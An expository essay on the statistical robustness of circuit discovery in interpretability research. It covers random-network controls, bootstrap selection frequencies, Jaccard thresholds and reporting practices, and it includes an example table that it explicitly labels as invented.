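Random circuits in a trained model provide one control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends another, running the whole method on a network with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "brain activity" that appeared to predict the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number they ran.

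A similar thing happens with probes, simple classifiers that analysts train to read information from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, told positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing. But when the same analysis compared BERT with 100 copies that had random weights, no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The words carry much of the information, and some of it survives random processing. Beating chance therefore didn't show that training had taught BERT to compute sentiment.

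To run the test, the analyst computes a score $T_{\text{obs}}$ for the trained network, such as probe accuracy or faithfulness, and scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$ for $B$ random networks. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1},$$

where the numerator counts the random networks that did at least as well, plus one. If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 it can be as low as 0.0099.

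Some results pass the control. In Pythia-160M, a probe could predict the locations of places from the initial word representations with an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38, while the final layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones. So training had added or preserved some geographical information.

When the control for a circuit is an untrained model, the score needs to be chosen carefully. An untrained GPT-2 small would barely respond to changing a name in an IOI prompt, so almost any circuit would have a KL divergence from it close to zero and would look highly faithful. The usual faithfulness formula would divide by a number close to zero. A partly trained version of the model that can already do some of the task may be a more informative control. Analysts can also randomise one part of the network or shuffle the correct answers. Each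 control tests a different alternative explanation, so analysts should report which one they used.

Stability also needs a control. A random network computes a fixed function, and some of its edges affect the output more than others, so a search could select the same edges from every sample of prompts even though training had built no mechanism for the task. An analyst who offers high inclusion frequencies as evidence of a learned mechanism should show that they are higher than the frequencies the same search produces in random networks.

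### When any faithful circuit will do

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether another search would find the same circuit. Nanda and colleagues judge interpretability by whether it helps solve concrete problems. By that standard, a developer who wants to remove a backdoor needs a circuit whose removal stops the attack and leaves the model otherwise intact. If several circuits would work, the developer can use any of them. Żukowska and colleagues' defence of OpenCLIP against misleading text worked this way, even though many edges in their circuits changed from sample to sample. A circuit can also give an analyst the idea for an experiment, and the experiment's result doesn't depend on where the idea came from.

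This view is right when the developer can test the outcome directly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts much of it but points out that usefulness tests also need controls and error estimates. If removing a random set of components stops the backdoor as well as removing the circuit does, identifying the circuit provided no benefit.

Finding a faithful circuit is not enough when the safety argument depends on what the circuit leaves out. Suppose a model decides on loans, and applicants' sex and occupation are closely related in the test data. A circuit that uses only occupation and another that uses only sex could both reproduce nearly all of the model's decisions. An auditor who found only the first might conclude that the model does not use sex. The auditor could check this by changing only the applicant's sex in an application and seeing whether the decision changes.

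## How should confidence in each component be tested and reported?

Researchers usually publish the circuit from a single search and report each component only as in or out. Readers can't tell which components another search would find again, or what changes would make a component drop out. Interpretability researchers and medical statisticians have proposed ways to report this information, but most proposals describe the circuit as a whole or cover only one source of instability.

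### Existing proposals

Méloux and colleagues recommend rerunning the whole discovery process on at least 100 bootstrap samples, then reporting the mean Jaccard index and how much the circuit's error varies. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean index is above 0.8. They also recommend that researchers justify their settings, test how the circuit changes under other settings and corruption strengths, and disclose if a mechanism appears only under particular ones.

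Mahale proposes a rule for circuits that a company might file as technical documentation under the EU's AI Act. The company lists every setting a competent analyst could defend, runs the search under all of them, and uses published code to turn each circuit into a standard description. The most common description must account for at least 80% of the results, or more if the regulator is stricter. For IOI in GPT-2 small, it accounted for 41%. The regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are right, but a company can make the rule easier to pass by using a vaguer description. With a description that could take only two values, the share rose to 73%, and a vaguer one might have passed.

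In medical statistics, Wallisch and colleagues recommend reporting four measures after variable selection: how often each variable is selected, how often each whole model is selected, and how much selection inflates each coefficient and increases its error. In their heart disease data, the chosen model appeared in only 6% of half-samples, though no other model appeared more often. In the models that included diabetes, its coefficient was about 45% too large on average. Standard software reports none of these measures, so Wallisch and colleagues built them into a free package.

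Official guidance is less demanding. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test medical prediction models. Under the checklist, researchers should describe how they chose the initial predictors, divided the data and set any thresholds, along with every step of model building. They should also say where to find the study protocol and give confidence intervals for the model's performance. No item covers how often a repeated analysis would select each predictor.

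The gap may exist partly because statisticians haven't settled what to recommend. The STRATOS initiative, which develops guidance for observational studies, has a group on variable selection. In *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms*, the group concludes that there is not yet enough evidence to recommend particular methods. It also notes that analysts widely ignore dependence between inclusion frequencies, such as when one variable replaces another.

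Checklists may also change practice only slowly. *TRIPOD statement* compares studies from before and after the first version of the checklist came out in 2015. The share that reported how they selected predictors rose from 62% to 70%, and the share that presented the full model rose from 27% to 42%. But the share that properly described the participants fell from 50% to 37%. A before-and-after comparison can't show how much the checklist caused these changes.

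### Why a single Jaccard cut-off is weak

How strict the 0.8 bar is depends on the size of the circuits. Two circuits of equal size need to share about 89% of their edges to reach it. If they have 900 edges each, they can differ on 100 and still pass. If they have seven, as EAP-IG's IOI circuits in Llama did, a single replaced edge makes them fail. Two random circuits that each keep 90% of a network's edges would pass with a score of 0.82.

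Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the index weights all edges equally, and suggest that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core of edges alongside others that are only sometimes selected.

A more basic problem is that the same mean index can come from very different inclusion frequencies. Suppose each run returns 100 edges. In one network, 89 of them are always the same and the other 11 come at random from a pool of thousands, so 89 edges have a frequency of 100% and the rest are close to zero. In another, each run draws its 100 edges at random from the same 112, so all 112 have a frequency of 89%. The mean index is about 0.8 in both networks, so readers can learn very little from it about whether a particular edge would be found again.

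### Two procedures called bootstrapping

"1,000 bootstrap resamples" can refer to either of two procedures. *F01 — Bootstrap Stability*, a web page on testing circuits, describes one that keeps the circuit fixed. The analyst resamples the evaluation prompts, recomputes the circuit's faithfulness each time, and divides the standard error of the faithfulness by its mean. A ratio below 0.03 counts as highly stable and one above 0.20 as unreliable.

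Méloux and colleagues instead rerun discovery on every resample, so each resample can produce a different circuit. Only this second procedure measures selection instability.

Suppose a circuit has a mean faithfulness of 0.90 on 400 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.30 between prompts. The standard error is 0.015 and its ratio to the mean is 0.017, so the score is highly stable. If half of all new searches would return a second, equally faithful circuit that shares no edges with the first, the ratio would still be 0.017, because the analyst never repeated the search. The ratio also depends on the size of the evaluation set. With 100 prompts it would be 0.033, which puts the same circuit in a lower category.

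The first procedure is still useful for showing how precisely the analyst has measured faithfulness, but the report has to state which procedure the analyst used. It also has to state what the seed controls, because the web page's companion test varies the seed that picks the evaluation prompts rather than a seed that affects the search.

### A procedure for testing components

1. **State the claim and the perturbations it must survive.** A claim that certain edges of GPT-2 small contribute to IOI should survive new names, a new search order and a new mask seed. It needn't survive retraining the model.
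2. **Set prompts aside before discovery.** The analyst shouldn't use these prompts to find circuits, tune settings or choose which components to group. If the claim covers several sentence templates, the reserved set should include templates that the search never saw.
3. **Vary the prompts, order and seed, both separately and together.** Each run should repeat the whole search, including any step that chooses a threshold or circuit size.
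4. **Record whether each run selects the component, and its score and sign.** If the method scores every component, the analyst should keep the scores from runs that left it out as well.
5. **Look for components that replace each other, and test them as a group.** This means counting how often a run selects at least one of them, then patching them all at once.
6. **Measure effects on the reserved prompts.** The report should give the effect of patching each component or group, with a confidence interval, and the faithfulness of the circuit as a whole.

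The first step matters because different claims are sensitive to different choices. In Mahale's grid, the combination of ablation and corruption explained 79% of the variation in log circuit size, and the evaluation metric explained less than 1%. The descriptions depended most on the metric, so standardising the ablation would have made circuit sizes more similar but done little to make the descriptions agree.

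Keeping all the scores in step 4 avoids the kind of inflation that Wallisch and colleagues found for diabetes, because the average also includes the runs in which the component looked weak. The sign shows whether the component pushes towards the right answer or against it. A component that every run selects has no dependable role if its score is positive in half the runs and negative in the rest. *Socio-ecological factors of health literacy and physical activity*, a study of older adults in China, reports both selection frequency and sign agreement for a lasso regression. It marks a variable as stable if at least 70% of 1,000 bootstrap samples select it and at least 90% of those give it the same sign.

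For step 6, the analyst should run the circuit with only its selected edges, since Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that keeping all of a component's outgoing edges can hide missing edges. Recording the answers prompt by prompt also helps. In Mahale's grid, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong 60% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015. Nearly all of that agreement came from the circuits having similar accuracy, not from succeeding on the same prompts.

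### Why the perturbations have to be combined

Changing one factor at a time can miss instability that appears only when two factors change together. Suppose ACDC has a threshold of 0.02, and edges A and B can replace each other. On each of two prompt samples, removing A alone raises the KL divergence by 0.005, and removing both edges raises it by 0.300. Removing B alone raises it by 0.025 on the first sample and 0.008 on the second. If ACDC tests A first, it removes A and keeps B on both samples. If it tests B first, it still keeps B on the first sample, but on the second it removes B and keeps A. A researcher who starts with the first sample and tests A first would therefore see a different circuit only after changing both the sample and the testing order.

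| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC tests A first | Keeps B | Keeps B |
| ACDC tests B first | Keeps B | Keeps A |

An analyst who starts in the top left cell gets B again after changing only the sample or only the order. The analyst would conclude that B is stable against both, and would never see the circuit that contains A.

A fully crossed design runs every combination, which quickly takes too much compute. With 50 prompt samples, 50 orders and 50 seeds, it would require 125,000 runs. An alternative that needs fewer runs is to vary each factor by itself, then add runs that draw all three at random. The single-factor runs help identify the cause of a change, and the random combinations show how often the component is selected when all three factors vary.

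Results across settings, such as the ablation method or the size threshold, belong in a separate table without confidence intervals. How often a component is selected across settings describes only the list of settings the analyst chose, as Parekh points out about CIRCUS.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst studies IOI with a search that first learns a mask and then tests the surviving edges one at a time, so both the seed and the testing order can affect the circuit. The analyst changes only the prompts in 50 runs, only the order in another 50, and only the seed in another 50. In 100 further runs, each run uses a new sample of prompts, a new order and a new seed.

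The table shows inclusion frequencies with 95% intervals. The effect is the fall in the logit difference when the analyst patches the edge on reserved prompts. Before starting, the analyst decided that an effect below 0.10 would be too small to matter.

| Edge | New prompts | New order | New seed | All three new | Effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 (0.90–1.00) | 0.50 (0.37–0.63) | 0.96 (0.87–0.99) | 0.50 (0.40–0.60) | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.08) | Undecided: depends on order |
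| B | 0.54 (0.40–0.67) | 0.48 (0.35–0.61) | 0.52 (0.39–0.65) | 0.51 (0.41–0.61) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) | Replaceable by C |
| C | 0.46 (0.33–0.60) | 0.52 (0.39–0.65) | 0.48 (0.35–0.61) | 0.49 (0.39–0.59) | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) | Replaceable by B |
| B or C | 1.00 (0.93–1.00) | 1.00 (0.93–1.00) | 1.00 (0.93–1.00) | 1.00 (0.96–1.00) | 0.90 (0.80 to 1.00), both patched | In, as a pair |
| D | 1.00 (0.93–1.00) | 1.00 (0.93–1.00) | 0.98 (0.90–1.00) | 0.99 (0.95–1.00) | 0.62 (0.54 to 0.70) | In |

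Edge D is the simple case. Nearly every run selects it, and patching it has a clear effect on new prompts.

Components B and C each appear in about half of the runs. Every run contains exactly one of them, which is the pattern that substitutes produce. Patching either one alone has almost no effect, but patching both lowers the logit difference by 0.90. The analyst should report the pair as part of the circuit without claiming which member the model uses. To guard against finding a pair by chance, the analyst identified it in the first 150 runs and checked it in the last 100.

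Half of the search orders leave out edge A, and patching it alone barely changes the model's behavior. A report that covered only new prompts would miss both problems and make A look excellent. Other edges can probably compensate for its absence, but no single one stands out. A sensible next step is to list the edges that appear mainly in runs without A and patch them together with A. Until then, the analyst can report that the default search order reliably finds A, but not that the model needs it.

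### What a pooled frequency hides

If the analyst pooled the 150 single-factor runs, A's frequency would be 0.81, but that number depends on how many runs of each kind the analyst did. Adding 150 more prompt samples with the same 98% success rate would raise it to 0.90 without any change to the edge or the search.

The column in which all three factors vary doesn't have this problem, but it can't show the cause of the instability. A and B have almost the same frequency there, and so would an edge whose score lies right at the cut-off and which enters or leaves only because the prompts change. That edge's single-factor frequency would be about 0.50 over prompts and either 0 or 1 over orders and seeds, depending on the default prompt sample. Larger prompt samples would probably settle whether that edge belongs, but they wouldn't help with A, which needs a group test.

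### Counting runs that aren't independent

A large number of runs can provide much less evidence than it seems to if the runs share prompt samples. Suppose an analyst runs each of 10 prompt samples with 50 seeds, and a component enters the circuit for eight of the samples whatever the seed. It appears in 400 of the 500 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.018, but the seed makes no difference, so there are only ten independent observations and the standard error is 0.126. More seeds wouldn't reduce it. The analyst can get a fair interval by resampling whole prompt samples, each with all its runs, instead of individual runs. The last 100 runs in the report's invented example avoid the problem because no two share a prompt sample, an order or a seed.

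Overlap scores have the same problem because pairs share circuits. A hundred circuits form 4,950 pairs, and each circuit appears in 99 of them. Mahale's 7,561 circuits formed more than 28 million pairs, so Mahale calculated the uncertainty by resampling circuits rather than pairs.

Agreement between two discovery methods isn't independent confirmation if they use the same prompts. *Review of guidance papers on regression modeling in statistical series* criticises a medical article for advising that a regression model is robust if forward selection and backward elimination agree. Both procedures use the same data, so chance patterns in it can lead them to the same mistake. Agreement between ACDC and EAP-IG helps rule out an error specific to one scoring method, but it doesn't replace testing on new prompts.

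### Choosing a threshold

The cut-offs of 0.8 for the Jaccard index and 70% for selection are conventions. A better threshold depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Suppose missing an important component costs 20 units, including an unimportant one costs 5, and a follow-up experiment that settles the question costs 1. If $p$ is the probability that the component matters, the expected costs are:

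- $20p$ for leaving it out;
- $5(1-p)$ for including it;
- 1 for testing it further.

The choice with the lowest expected loss is to leave the component out if $p$ is below 5%, include it if $p$ is above 80%, and test it if $p$ is in between. For a monitor that must not miss any route to a dangerous behaviour, a miss is much worse, so even a component with a small chance of mattering is worth testing. For a short explanation of how a model works, including a component that doesn't matter may be worse than missing one that does.

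An inclusion frequency isn't the same as $p$. Two edges can both have a frequency of about 0.5 even though one, like edge B, belongs to a pair that certainly matters and the other is near the cut-off and may not matter at all. The analyst can estimate $p$ for components with similar frequencies by patching a random sample of them, together with any substitutes, on new prompts. If 10 out of 50 sampled components with frequencies between 0.4 and 0.6 have an effect above the chosen minimum, $p$ is about 20% for that group. Under the assumptions above, each component in the group is worth a follow-up test.

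### Cost

Based on the timings that Bhaskar and colleagues reported for 200 IOI prompts, the 250 runs in the example would take about eight days with Edge Pruning and 54 days with ACDC on one processor, although they can run in parallel. No method needs every column. ACDC has no mask seed, and EAP-IG has neither a mask seed nor a search order, so its scores need recomputing only when the prompts or settings change.

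It makes sense to start with the perturbation most likely to disprove the claim that a component is stable. If the component's true selection frequency were 90%, it would appear in five or fewer of ten random orders less than 0.2% of the time. An analyst who sees that result can drop the claim and use the remaining computation to find what replaces the component.

Better software would also make repeated searches easier to run and compare. In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) put thirteen discovery methods behind one interface and save each component's score with the settings that produced it. They report that EAP, EAP-IG and a related method give highly stable circuits when the data are resampled. Méloux and colleagues found much less stability, but they selected individual edges, while *CircuitKIT* scores whole heads and MLP blocks, or single neurons. A report therefore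 has to state what kind of component its selection frequencies describe.

### Selective reporting

An analyst can mislead readers without reporting a single false number, for example by publishing only the first column of the invented table.

Trying several perturbations and reporting the most favourable result also inflates confidence. Suppose a component's true selection frequency is 70% under each of five perturbations. In one batch of 20 runs, it has about a 4% chance of being selected in at least 90% of them. If the analyst runs a separate batch for each perturbation, the chance that at least one batch reaches 90% is about 17%.

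Failed runs can hide a similar bias. Mahale's rule for choosing a circuit size rejected 0.3% of combinations under one evaluation metric and 78% under another, so most of the surviving circuits come from a single metric. Mahale therefore wants analysts to publish the rejection rate for every option they tried.

The best protection is to publish the list of perturbations, the number of runs and the thresholds before starting, as Mahale did. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* has a useful format for reporting the analyses afterwards. It includes a profile that summarises every analysis in a study, so that readers can see those left out of the main results. For a circuit, the profile would list every search, including failed runs and any perturbation that the analyst added after seeing the results. It should also name the perturbations that nobody tested,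 because readers could easily mistake an empty column in the table for a stable result.
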